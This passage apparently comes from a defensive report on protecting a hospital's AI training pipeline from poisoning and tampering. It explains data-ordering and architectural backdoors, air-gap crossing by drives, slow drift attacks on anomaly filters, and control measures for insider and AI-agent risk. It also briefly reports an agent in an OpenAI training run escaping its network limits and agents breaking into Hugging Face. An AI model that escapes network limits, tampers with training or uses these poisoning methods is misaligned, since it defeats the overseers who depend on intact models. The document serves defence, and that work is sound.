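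Later that year, Lasso Security searched public code and Hugging Face for access tokens. It found more than 1,600 that still worked. Of these, 655 had write permission, some for the accounts of large organisations. Lasso's researchers could have used them to alter widely used models and datasets, but they warned the owners.

Private networks contain exposed credentials too. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes attacks that his team at IBM carried out for clients to test their defences. In one, a data scientist had left a password in plain text in a notebook, a file that combines code with its results. In another, the team found an access token on a shared drive and used it to edit training code, which the client's systems then fetched and ran automatically.

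Hawkins also lists the permissions that each attack required. To replace a stored model in Amazon's training service, an attacker needed write access to the underlying storage but only read access to the service itself. An administrator who checked only the training service would have seen a read-only account that looked harmless. The hospital therefore has to check every route to a file, including the storage system, the backup software and the tools for managing machines.

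The table separates known changes from changes the same access would have allowed. The last two columns are partly inference, especially for ByteDance, where the facts are disputed.

| Case | Known changes | What the same access allowed | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Interrupted training jobs; ByteDance also reports altered code | Subtle changes to what a model learned | Separate access for each project; hash checks on library files |
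| Beijing deletion | 89 terabytes deleted | Small edits to training material | Cancelled logins; limited administrator rights; approval for mass deletion |
| Microsoft's storage link | None reported | Replacing models that the public downloaded | A read-only link to the right files, with an early expiry date |
| Tokens found by Lasso | None reported | Altering other organisations' models and datasets | Short-lived tokens; automatic searches for published credentials |
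| IBM's exercises | Changes made as part of the test | Replacing models and running code on training machines | Protected storage for passwords; approval before new code runs |

The lack of reported changes is weak evidence that none took place. The Microsoft link was public for almost three years, and only a hash recorded before the link became public could show that a model file was still the original.

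### Changing what a model learns without changing its data

Protecting the data files would not have prevented the altered data order that ByteDance's researchers describe, because the change could have left every training example intact. The order matters because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each training step moves the weight halfway towards the example the model has just read. If the model reads 0 and then 10, the weight ends at 5. If it reads 10 and then 0, the weight goes to 5 and then to 2.5. The same data in a different order produces a different model.

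Real training uses much smaller steps. If each step covers a fraction η of the distance instead of half, the two results are 10η and 10η(1 − η), which differ by

10η²

At a learning rate of η = 0.01, swapping the order of two examples changes the weight by 0.001, while the weight moves about 0.1 in total. This effect is small, but someone who controls the order of a whole run can add up many such differences.

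In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues turned this effect into an attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. By rearranging batches of unmodified examples, they could slow a model's learning or undo much of its progress. They also planted backdoors by picking ordinary examples whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of poisoned ones. The attacker didn't need to see the model and could plan the order using a substitute. The experiments used fairly small image and text classifiers, so they don't establish how well the attack would work on a large language model.

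A hash check on the notes would not detect an attack that changes only their order. The hospital also has to control the random seed, the batch size and the code that shuffles the notes, since together these determine the order. An engineer who could choose the seed might try thousands and keep the one with the most useful result, although this gives far less control than arranging the notes directly. To prevent such a search, two people could each choose a secret number and publish its hash, then reveal their numbers once both hashes are public. The software would combine the numbers into a seed that neither could have predicted.

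Checking the order of the notes afterwards takes few resources. If the training job records each note's position as a four-byte number, one pass through 100,000 notes produces a 400-kilobyte log. An auditor can recalculate the order from the approved seed and compare it with the log. A compromised job could write a false log, so the auditor would also have to repeat parts of the training from saved checkpoints.

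An attacker can also put a backdoor in the model's design. An ordinary backdoor is stored in the weights, so a developer can remove it by discarding them and training a new model on clean data. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues described a backdoor that survives this. They added a path to an image classifier's design that carried a signal from the input to a late stage of the network when a certain pattern appeared in the image. The path used no learned weights, so it remained after retraining from scratch.

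The remedy is to restore a trusted copy of the design, which is possible only if the hospital has protected one. OWASP points out that a model usually comes with other files, including its configuration, its vocabulary and the code that runs it, and that a change to any of them could be malicious. These files need the same approval and signatures as the weights. Human reviewers may still miss a well-disguised flaw. In a later study, *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford and colleagues found that developers recognised suspicious components as backdoors less than half the time.

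### AI agents that write pipeline code

If an engineer at the hospital asks an AI agent to speed up the program that loads the notes, the agent edits code that controls which notes the model reads and in what order. Guo and Tomlinson count such agents as insiders because they act autonomously and have access to internal systems.

An agent can do harm without any hostile aim. It may make a mistake, or it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or a code comment. Banerjee and Aarne add that a model with goals of its own could tamper with the training of its successor, though they judged that current models probably lacked the ability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not tampering with a successor's training, but the hospital would be unwise to assume that agents are unable to misuse their access.

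Guo and Tomlinson recommend a "zero trust" design, in which the system checks the identity and rights of every user, device, program and workflow at each request, instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. They also want a technical mechanism that requires a human's final approval for critical actions, such as releasing a model. At the hospital, changes to data selection, seeds, filters and the model's design seem just as critical.

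An agent should have its own account, with credentials that expire when its task ends. If it uses an engineer's login, it gains all of her rights, and no one can tell from the logs which of them made a change. The agent also shouldn't be able to approve anything, including the work of other agents.

The number of changes may be harder to manage than the permissions. If agents submit 200 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to read, each of the two reviewers needs 33 hours to read one day's changes. They will soon start approving changes without reading them. The hospital could limit how many changes agents submit, or keep agents away from the parts of the code that affect what the model learns. A second AI model, preferably from another developer, could check the first one's work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using models from several developers so that one compromised model does not affect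 all the checks. The second model's opinion could help the human reviewers decide what to read closely, but it shouldn't count as one of the two approvals.

### The cost in research time

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these measures slow work considerably, and see this as a reason companies don't adopt them. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters between teams so that no insider understands the whole system, but they warn that this could produce worse filters and concentrate power in the few people who still see everything.

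For the hospital, waiting for approval slows work more than reviewing the changes does. If ten engineers submit a total of 20 changes a week, and two reviewers each spend half an hour on every change, the reviews take 20 hours, or about 5% of the team's time. But an engineer who tries five settings in an afternoon could need a week if each one had to wait a day for approval.

The hospital can avoid most of this by separating experiments from the runs that produce models for doctors. Engineers could change code and settings freely on a copy of the data, in an area that can't write to the controlled store or release a model. Once they settled on a design, they would submit it for approval and train the final model from the approved code, with a new seed. Someone could still sabotage the experiments and mislead the team about which design works best, but unapproved changes would stay out of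 the released model.

Weak controls can also waste a lot of research time. ByteDance's researchers say the video team spent more than two months looking for faults, with engineers working in shifts around the clock. Separate logins and a daily hash check of the software libraries would have slowed them far less. Both would be worth having even in a small research group, though requiring two approvals for every experiment there probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

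### Collusion and senior staff

Two-person approval fails if the approvers are working with the author. The risk is greatest when authors choose their own reviewers. Suppose three of ten engineers collude and one of them submits a malicious change. If she picks her accomplices as reviewers, the change goes through. If software picks two reviewers at random from the other nine, the chance that it picks both accomplices is 1 in 36, or about 3%. The software must keep the same reviewers if she withdraws the change and resubmits it, or she could keep trying until it picked them.

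An honest reviewer may still miss the problem, or hesitate to challenge a friend or a manager. Choosing one approver from outside the engineering team would help. A clinician, for example, probably couldn't judge a change to the training code, but could ask why an update altered old notes.

Senior people are harder to control because they can often change the rules themselves. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of what can happen when powerful people face little scrutiny. They are concerned about executives of leading AI companies, who would have far more to gain than a hospital manager. But the head of the hospital's IT department might order an administrator to skip a review before a deadline, and the administrator might well obey.

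Banning overrides would be impractical, since staff may need to withdraw a dangerous model at night. An emergency override could let one person stop a training run or withdraw a model, but not add data or release anything. Any wider override should expire within hours and immediately notify someone who doesn't report to the person using it, such as the hospital's patient safety officer or an outside auditor. If the person notified also holds a copy of the tamper-evident change record, a manager can't later delete the override from the record undetected. A chief executive who can dismiss the safety officer and replace the auditor could still get around these controls, but other people would notice.

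## Isolating the training run from outside networks

Approvals and limited accounts protect a training run only if nobody can bypass them. A network connection may let an intruder do so, because a flaw in a server program can give the intruder administrator rights without a login. The connection also lets the training job fetch things nobody has approved, such as a new software package or a changed web page. Isolation reduces or removes these connections. People use "isolation" for several weaker arrangements too, but only complete isolation amounts to disconnected training.

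### Degrees of isolation

In the weakest arrangement, a firewall blocks every connection the training machines try to open, except to a short list of approved addresses. The hospital might approve only its own package server, which holds copies of software that staff have reviewed. Blocking outbound traffic helps against intruders because malicious software usually has to connect to an outside machine to get instructions or send stolen data. The list of approved addresses is the weak point. If it includes a public code site, anyone who can publish there may be able to get a file onto the training machines.

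A rate-limited gateway sends all traffic through one point and caps its volume. Guo and Tomlinson suggest such limits, in both directions, for some high-security data centres. Rate limits protect the secrecy of large models but do almost nothing for the integrity of training data, because poisoned documents can be very small. At 1 megabit per second, copying out the hospital's 14-gigabyte model would take 31 hours, and copying out a one-terabyte model would take about three months. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment come to only about 1.7 megabytes, at four characters per token, and could get in within 14 seconds.

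A one-way transfer device, or data diode, lets data travel in a single direction. A typical one is a fibre-optic link with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other, so no software fault can reverse it. If the device points into the training network, it protects secrecy, because staff can load data but nothing can leak out through the link. A poisoned file can still get in, although an intruder who sends in malicious software receives no reply showing whether it worked. If the device points outwards, it protects integrity, because logs and finished models can leave but nobody can use the link to change anything inside.

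A fully air-gapped system has no network connection in either direction, so people carry files across on drives. It's easy to believe that a system is air-gapped when it isn't. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a small processor built into most data-centre servers for remote maintenance. It has its own network, works independently of the operating system, and can change start-up settings and install firmware (the low-level software that runs a device). If the hospital unplugged the main network cable but left the maintenance network connected to its offices, an intruder could still reach the training machines.

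### One disconnected run

The hospital could let engineers experiment on connected machines and use offline machines only for the training run that produces a model for doctors.

1. Build the software. On a connected machine, an engineer assembles the training program and every package it needs, each fixed to an exact version. A colleague repeats the build on another machine, and they compare the hashes and explain any difference.
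2. Sign everything. Two approvers sign a manifest, which lists the hash of every file in the software, the base model and the admitted dataset.
3. Load a drive. Staff copy the listed files and the signed manifest onto a new, encrypted drive that the hospital bought itself.
4. Use a transfer station. A standalone computer outside the isolated room scans the drive and copies only those files to a second drive, which staff then carry in. The first drive stays outside.
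5. Verify inside. A program on the isolated network checks the signatures and hashes, and rejects any file that is missing from the manifest.
6. Rebuild and train. Staff erase the training machines, reinstall them from the signed software and start the run.
7. Inspect. Staff compare the logs with the approved settings and test the model while the checkpoints are still at hand.
8. Carry out the model. Two people sign the weights and copy them to a blank drive, in a file format that can hold numbers but not programs. The hospital's live system verifies the signature before installing the model.

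The transfer station protects against the drive as well as the files on it. A USB drive contains a small processor, and an attacker can reprogram it to act like a keyboard and type commands. In step 5, the public keys that verify the signatures must already be inside, because someone who replaced the files on the drive could also replace any keys that arrived with them.

Staff reinstall the operating system on each machine in step 6 because unplugging a cable doesn't remove anything an intruder installed earlier. Even this may not be enough, since Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive a new operating system and a new disk. The hospital should therefore keep a few machines for these runs only, instead of borrowing servers that have spent a year on the office network.

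Step 8 creates a secrecy problem because the model may have memorised parts of patients' notes. Guo and Tomlinson point out that it is difficult to prove a model hasn't. An air gap gives those notes limited protection if staff then take out a 14-gigabyte file that may contain some of them.

### What NIST's draft asks for

In their July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones. Data preparation and training take place in the computing zone. The data storage zone holds datasets and models. Users and outside systems connect through the access zone, and administrators use the management zone to schedule jobs, monitor activity and keep logs.

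Data transfer nodes are dedicated machines that move files between outside storage and the fast storage inside the isolated network. They let data enter without interrupting training, and staff can monitor and log arrivals in one place. Such a node would be a sensible place for the hospital to enforce the signature check, so that nothing unsigned reaches the controlled store.

The draft does not call for isolation as a general rule. Guo and Tomlinson note that training often relies on data streaming in from outside, and their reference design includes the connections this requires. They say data centres must "sometimes" add an air gap to encryption, access management and monitoring, so that training sets "remain untainted and legally compliant". Legal compliance here largely means secrecy, since the laws they cite protect personal, medical and government information, whereas "untainted" refers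 to the data's integrity, which an air gap can protect only from contamination arriving over the network.

The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and the wider supply chain to related work. Its details may change in response to public comments, which closed on 25 September 2026.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), which advises operators of critical infrastructure on isolating vital systems, recommends grouping machines into zones that are equally critical and face similar threats. By that rule, the computer that unpacks downloaded web text shouldn't share a zone with the one that trains the hospital's model, even if the same team runs both.

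### Security Level 5

The most demanding design is for developers of the most capable models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security. Level 5, or SL5, is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from leading AI companies. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars.

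One design puts development, training and internal use of the models on a network with no external connections. Within it, smaller isolated areas called Weight Enclaves hold the models that need the most protection. Training takes place in these enclaves because it requires direct access to the weights. Only tested and signed code can run there, and engineers can't write and try out code interactively. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave it.

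All data from outside first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens the data for poison and other hostile content, and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. Staff record which version of the screening software checked each dataset, so they can recheck old data when the software improves.

The table separates the two aims. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect both, but several of their measures help with only one.

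| SL5 measure | Effect on secrecy | Effect on integrity |
|---|---|---|
| No external network connections | Removes the usual route for stealing data remotely | Removes the usual route for changing data remotely |
| Cap on data leaving an enclave | Makes copying a large model impractically slow | Almost none |
| Signed code only | Keeps out unapproved programs that could copy weights | Keeps out unapproved changes to training code |
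| Staging and screening of outside data | Little | Catches some poison |
| Shielding against radio emissions | Makes eavesdropping harder | Almost none |
| Encrypted links between sites | Hides the data in transit | Reveals changes made in transit |

Screening outside data is the main integrity measure in the table, and also the least reliable. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that detecting hostile content is an unsolved problem and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Even this design would therefore let in some poisoned documents.

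The task force also uses "air-gapped" more loosely than the strict definition allows. Its network can join several sites over encrypted links, which may run through territory the organisation doesn't control. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues still list the security of long-distance links as an open question.

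No AI company is known to have built such a system. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page on the project, acknowledges that current best practice falls short of SL5. The task force wants companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

Designs for isolated facilities that run finished models are more advanced than designs for isolated training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that use data diodes and strict partitions to protect both confidentiality and integrity, and concludes that organisations could build them today with proven technology. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends small pilot facilities that run models but don't pretrain them. Running a model is easier to isolate because the weights arrive once and each request is small. Training requires importing large amounts of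 data written by many strangers, so success with facilities that only run models wouldn't show that training facilities are safe.

### The Lincoln Laboratory report

In February 2026, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory published *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), which makes a more general argument for isolation. The paper recommends air-gapped language models over models accessed through a cloud provider for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. The US Air Force's AI Accelerator programme sponsored the work.

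Most of the reasons given for an air gap concern secrecy and control. They include the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT, the provider's ability to see every query, and laws that restrict where organisations may send data. Integrity is also listed as one of several benefits. An air gap supports integrity in one respect, since a provider can't silently replace a model that runs on a hospital's own isolated machines.

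Viggh and Tsagaratos also worry that a cloud model's hidden biases could influence executives' decisions. Isolation alone wouldn't solve this, because a base model with a hidden bias behaves the same behind an air gap. It would help here only by letting the hospital test a fixed copy of the model for as long as it likes.

### Training on classified data

Armed forces already use isolated networks for classified work, so they are an obvious place to look for examples of disconnected training. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models could previously read such data but not learn from it. Training would take place in an accredited data centre, using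 a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely, and only with security clearance. Officials planned to test the idea first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* relays the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Later news doesn't settle whether the training has begun. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that the Pentagon signed agreements in May with seven companies to deploy AI systems on classified networks, but deploying a model there doesn't require training it there. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described early deployments of "military-tuned" models in September, but developers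 could have tuned those on unclassified data.

The reported safeguards mainly protect secrecy. Copying the company's base model into the accredited data centre would bring in any backdoor it contains. Classified data may contain deliberate falsehoods, because surveillance reports record what an adversary chose to let people see. Clearance rules also limit how many people can check the data, much as privacy rules do at a hospital.

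### What isolation stops

The table compares the weakest and strongest forms of isolation. Its verdicts are judgements based on how each attack works, since nobody has tested these threats side by side.

| Threat | Outbound connections blocked | Full air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Harder | Stopped, except for malicious software that staff carry in |
| Live changes to remote data | Stopped, unless the source is on the approved list | Stopped |
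| Poisoned documents already admitted | No effect | No effect |
| Compromised software packages | Live downloads stopped; imported copies still run | Live downloads stopped; imported copies still run |
| Insiders | Little effect | Remote access removed; people in the room can still make changes |
| Tampered hardware | Outside control harder | Outside control mostly stopped; built-in faults remain |

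An air gap is most effective against remote intrusion, because an intruder can't send commands to a machine with no outside connection. If the operator only blocks outbound connections, an intruder may still find a flaw in the firewall or in a service that accepts inbound connections. Malicious software can cross an air gap on a drive, but its author has to write its instructions in advance, without knowing exactly what it will find.

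If a training job reads files from web addresses during the run, whoever takes over a lapsed domain could serve something different from what staff checked. A disconnected job can read only the copies that staff imported. The hospital would get much the same protection from batch training on a connected machine, provided it copied the files first and trained only on the copies.

Isolation does not keep out poisoned documents that the hospital has already accepted, because they are listed in the signed manifest and staff carry them in with the rest of the data.

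Isolation only partly protects against malicious software packages. In December 2022, according to Guo and Tomlinson, attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, through a malicious package called torchtriton that it depended on. A disconnected machine can't download such a package automatically, and waiting a week or two before importing new versions gives other users time to discover the problem. But if staff import the package before anyone discovers the problem, it will run, and it could alter the weights even though it couldn't send stolen data over a network.

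An insider who could once log in from home has to enter the room, where colleagues may see her and the door system records her visit. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorised people in the protected areas at all times. However, an air gap gives new power to whoever carries the drives, so the approval rules for data and code matter as much on an isolated network as on a connected one.

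Tampered hardware is the hardest threat for the hospital to handle. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other security measure. An air gap would stop that person from sending the chip commands over a network, but the chip could still run instructions built into it. The task force wants developers to inspect critical components, using methods such as X-ray imaging. The hospital couldn't realistically do this and would have to rely on its supplier.

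### How attackers have crossed air gaps

The best-known malware to cross an air gap is Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010. It reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, most likely on a removable drive. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. This was an attack on integrity, and it needed no live connection to the attackers because they had studied the plant's equipment in advance.

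The security company ESET later surveyed the known malware built for isolated networks, including Stuxnet, and found that all of it used USB drives to cross the air gap. No one has reported that any of these attacks targeted a training run, but they show that well-funded attackers can cross an air gap when people regularly carry drives over it. The hospital's staff would have to carry drives across for every run.

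Signals attract more attention than drives, probably because the experiments are so striking. Researchers have made infected computers leak data through sound, heat, flashing lights and radio waves. Some leaks don't require an infection, since electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals as it works. ESET found no known real attack that used such signals to cross an air gap.

Signals are mainly a threat to secrecy. A spy who picks up radio emissions from a training machine may learn a key or a password, but listening doesn't change the data. To poison a model, an attacker has to get something in, and a removable drive can bring in thousands of documents, or a program, in a form the machines are meant to read. The hospital would therefore do better to spend money on a transfer station than on a shielded room. Hidden radio equipment is an exception, because an attacker could use it to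 send commands in. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices from their protected areas, and the hospital could do the same at almost no cost.

### Training that uses tools

Developers often train AI agents by letting them practise with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and rewarding successful attempts. In September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside service despite limits on its network access. Developers who train agents therefore have to design network limits that contain the model as well as keep intruders out.

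Access to outside networks threatens the integrity of a run because anything an agent reads during practice can affect what it learns. If the agent reaches an outside page, text that nobody approved enters the run, and there may be no signed copy to examine afterwards. The run is then neither disconnected nor, strictly speaking, batch training.

It is safer to put the tools inside the isolated network. The agent could search a stored collection of web pages, install packages from a local server and practise on imitation websites, all of which staff can check and sign beforehand. However, an agent that has only used a frozen copy of the web may perform worse on the live web. The stored pages also need the same admission checks as other training data.

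The SL5 design also covers AI models that write and run their own research experiments. These experiments run outside the Weight Enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their first draft contains no measures specifically for a model that tries to sabotage research or escape, although many of its defences against states would also help. The hospital has the simpler option of training its note-summarising model without tools, because the model doesn't need them during training.

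### The costs of isolation

Imports are slow mainly because people have to approve, scan and carry in each one. The hospital's 100,000 notes, at 2 kilobytes each, would take up only 200 megabytes and would fit on a cheap drive along with the base model. But if each import takes two working days, an engineer who discovers five missing packages one after another loses two weeks. The team can avoid most of this delay by rehearsing the run on an identical machine outside the isolated environment, with invented notes and the network cable unplugged.

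Security patches also arrive late. If the hospital imports them once a month, a new patch waits about 15 days on average. Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. An air gap makes most flaws harder to reach, so the delay is less dangerous than it would be on a connected server. It still matters when an infected file gets in, because the file may exploit flaws that everyone else fixed weeks ago. The transfer station should receive its patches first because it handles untrusted drives.

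Network isolation disrupts training most when the run is spread across several sites. Developers split training this way when one site can't supply enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links its data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables. The sites have to keep exchanging gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights. But under the SL5 draft, enclaves can't connect to each other directly, and any transfer above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

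A full set of gradients for the hospital's model takes up 14 gigabytes, as much as the weights. If several sites exchanged gradients by courier after each of the run's 3,125 training steps, at one trip a day, the run would take more than eight years. To finish sooner, the sites would have to train separately for many steps between exchanges, which would change the training method and might affect the model's quality. Thiergart and colleagues suggest speculatively that couriers could make daily exchanges for one kind of training, but accept that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rules.

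Isolation also restricts where people can work. In the conference talk *So you think you can airgap? (No.)*, Edher (2026), an infrastructure and security specialist at Anthropic, reportedly described a true air gap as impractical for research by remote staff. The SL5 draft allows remote offices on the isolated network, but each must meet the same physical requirements as the data centre, which would rule out working from home.

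Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The hospital would need a locked room, a few dedicated machines and a transfer station, and its main expense would probably be staff time.

### How much isolation reduces poisoning

No published study appears to have measured how well isolating a training run protects its data. The main poisoning experiments began with the poisoned documents already in the dataset, so they can't show what isolation would have kept out. The designs from NIST and the SL5 Task Force are based on reasoning about how attacks work, and neither document reports a comparison between isolated and connected training.

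Researchers could measure how much isolation helps by comparing two copies of a training pipeline, one connected and one isolated. Two teams of testers with the same budget would each try to plant a behaviour in one copy, and the researchers would count how often each team succeeded. The test would need many attempts and a realistic set of routes into the data, because isolation would look almost perfect if the testers could use only network attacks and useless if they could use only planted documents.

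If 80% of successful poisoning came from documents that staff had admitted in good faith, even perfect isolation of the training run could prevent at most 20% of it. Nobody knows the real percentage, and it surely differs between organisations. It is probably high at a hospital, where many people contribute to the records.

For the hospital, blocking outbound connections and running a local package server seem worthwhile for all training, because they cost little and remove live downloads. A full air gap is reasonable for the release run, which would probably take no more than a few days. Air-gapping every experiment probably wouldn't be worth the staff time, which would do more good if clinicians spent it reading samples of the notes.

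## Retraining and updating without letting compromised data in

An isolated, carefully checked training run protects only the model version it produces, and the hospital will want to replace that version within months.

### What enters at each update

Each update consists mostly of new patient records. At 5,000 notes a month, the hospital would add as many notes in 20 months as its first dataset contained. Updates also include doctors' corrections and ratings. The hospital will occasionally move to a newer base model, which it has to test from the beginning. Staff also have to install security patches, and any new version of a software package could contain malicious code.

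Some of the new records will contain text that the model generated. If a doctor pastes the model's summary into a patient's note, the next update trains on it, so a false statement the model produced in March can enter the June training data under the doctor's name. The record system could mark generated text so that staff can leave it out.

Small risks add up over many updates. Suppose each monthly update independently has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of admitting enough poisoned data to matter. The chance that at least one does is 22% after a year and 52% after three years. Checks that seem good enough for a single run may therefore be too weak for a model that the hospital updates for years.

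Engineers also have to choose where each update starts. If they continue training the current model, any backdoor in its weights passes into the next version, though later clean notes may weaken it. If they retrain the base model on the whole dataset, they discard the current weights, but this removes a backdoor only if the base model didn't already contain it and staff have deleted the poisoned notes.

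### How a slow attack shifts a filter

A filter that looks for unusual notes has to adapt as normal notes change. An attacker can exploit this to shift what the filter accepts before submitting the most suspicious material.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how much material such an attack requires. The paper studies a simple detector for attacks on websites, but the hospital could filter notes in the same way. Software turns each note into a list of numbers that gives its position in a mathematical space, then averages the positions of n earlier notes to find their centre. The software accepts a new note that lies within a distance r of the centre, then recalculates the centre with that note included.

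The attacker in this analysis knows how the detector works and can add points but not change existing ones. The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point that currently lies outside the accepted region. Kloft and Laskov proved that, for a detector that averages in this way, the attacker's best method is to place each new point at the edge of that region, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts the point, the centre moves slightly towards the target, and the edge moves with it.

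If the detector keeps every old point, each addition moves the centre less than the one before, because the average covers more points. After i additions the centre has moved by

r/(n + 1) + r/(n + 2) + … + r/(n + i) ≈ r ln(1 + i/n)

Moving it by D times the radius therefore takes about

i = n(e^D − 1)

points. Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006. It makes large shifts very expensive, but a detector that never forgets also adapts poorly to honest change.

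Kloft and Laskov's main contribution concerns a detector that keeps only a fixed number of points, n, and drops one whenever it adds one. Each of the attacker's points then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before, so the attacker needs only

i = nD

This formula applies when the detector discards an average point each time. Discarding a random point gives the same result on average. The researchers also tried discarding the old point closest to the new one, which seemed likely to preserve more variety, but the attacker's progress was still linear.

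The table uses n = 1,000. Its second and third columns assume that the attacker supplies all the new data.

| Shift in the centre | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed with a fixed window | Share of new data needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 r | 62 | 60 | 6% |
| 0.18 r | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 r | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 r | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 3 r | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

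The last column covers the more realistic case in which honest people also supply data. Honest points pull the centre back towards its original position, and they pull harder the further it has moved. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, the push and the pull balance when

ν × r = (1 − ν) × drift

so the average drift settles near rν/(1 − ν). An attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by only about 0.05 r, even with unlimited time.

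This limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting every honest point. In practice, once the centre has moved far enough, some honest points fall outside the boundary and no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend monitoring the false-alarm rate. If it passes a set threshold, the operator restores an earlier safe state and pauses the updates. With a threshold of 0.5%, an attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by only about 0.06 r.

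### Which limit matters more in practice

The researchers tested their formulas on web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 kinds of real attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At these distances, keeping all the old data makes little difference, as the first two rows of the table show. Against a detector with 250 training points, an attacker who controlled all the new data had to replace at most 35% of the points to succeed.

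The attacker's share of the data mattered much more. The formula predicted that different attacks would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of an attack predicted to need 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. This is unusually close agreement between theory and experiment, though the detector was very simple.

The hospital should therefore limit how much of each update can come from one source, such as a single author, clinic or website. A 5% limit would keep the drift of a filter like this to about 0.05 r unless several sources worked together.

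A percentage limit protects less against a backdoor in the language model itself, because Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Five per cent of a 5,000-note update is 250 notes, well above the 50 to 90 that were enough for their simple fine-tuning backdoor. The hospital also needs to limit the number of notes from each author across the whole dataset, not just within each update. Otherwise, someone who added 20 poisoned notes a month would have 60 in the dataset after three months.

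A strict limit on notes per author is hard to meet. If no author could contribute more than 40 notes, a dataset of 100,000 would need at least 2,500 authors. A hospital with fewer authors would have to train on fewer notes or accept a looser limit. Copying text between notes also weakens the limit, because one author's false sentence may appear in notes that many others have signed.

Keeping old notes helps the filter by giving it a fixed reference, but it can harm the model by letting poison accumulate in the training set. If an attacker adds ten poisoned notes a month, a hospital that keeps everything will have 60 in its training set after six months, while one that trains only on the latest three months will never have more than 30. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small set of old, carefully read notes for the filter and to remove unread notes from the training set as they age.

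### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) shows how an attacker can benefit from repeated retraining. The researchers used traffic data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites, to study a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic.

The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how measurements vary together. It learned four such patterns from a week of traffic, measured every five minutes on each of 54 links, and raised an alarm when later traffic didn't fit them. The attacker controlled one site and added meaningless traffic to one route during the training week. The detector learned to treat large swings on that route as normal, which made it more likely to miss a flood there the following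 week.

With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The more effective method added the most traffic when the route was already busy, so the attacker had to know something about current traffic but didn't need access to the detector.

The researchers also tried a "boiling frog" strategy, in which the attacker slowly increases the extra traffic while the operator retrains the detector each week. Each retraining added the previous week's increase to the detector's baseline for normal traffic. Growth of 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of escaping detection. If the increases compounded, traffic would end only about 16% above its starting level.

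Letting the detector learn more than four patterns didn't help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence for this type of detector that replaces PCA with a related method less influenced by extreme measurements. This reduces the effect of poisoned data without anyone having to identify it.

Slow poisoning works better in some fields than in others. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied neural networks that detect attacks on industrial control systems and keep learning during operation. They found that an attacker could poison these detectors, but that the detectors were more resistant than models in other fields. One plausible reason is that physical equipment limits which combinations of readings can occur, while notes written in ordinary language have no such limits.

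### Telling drift from an attack

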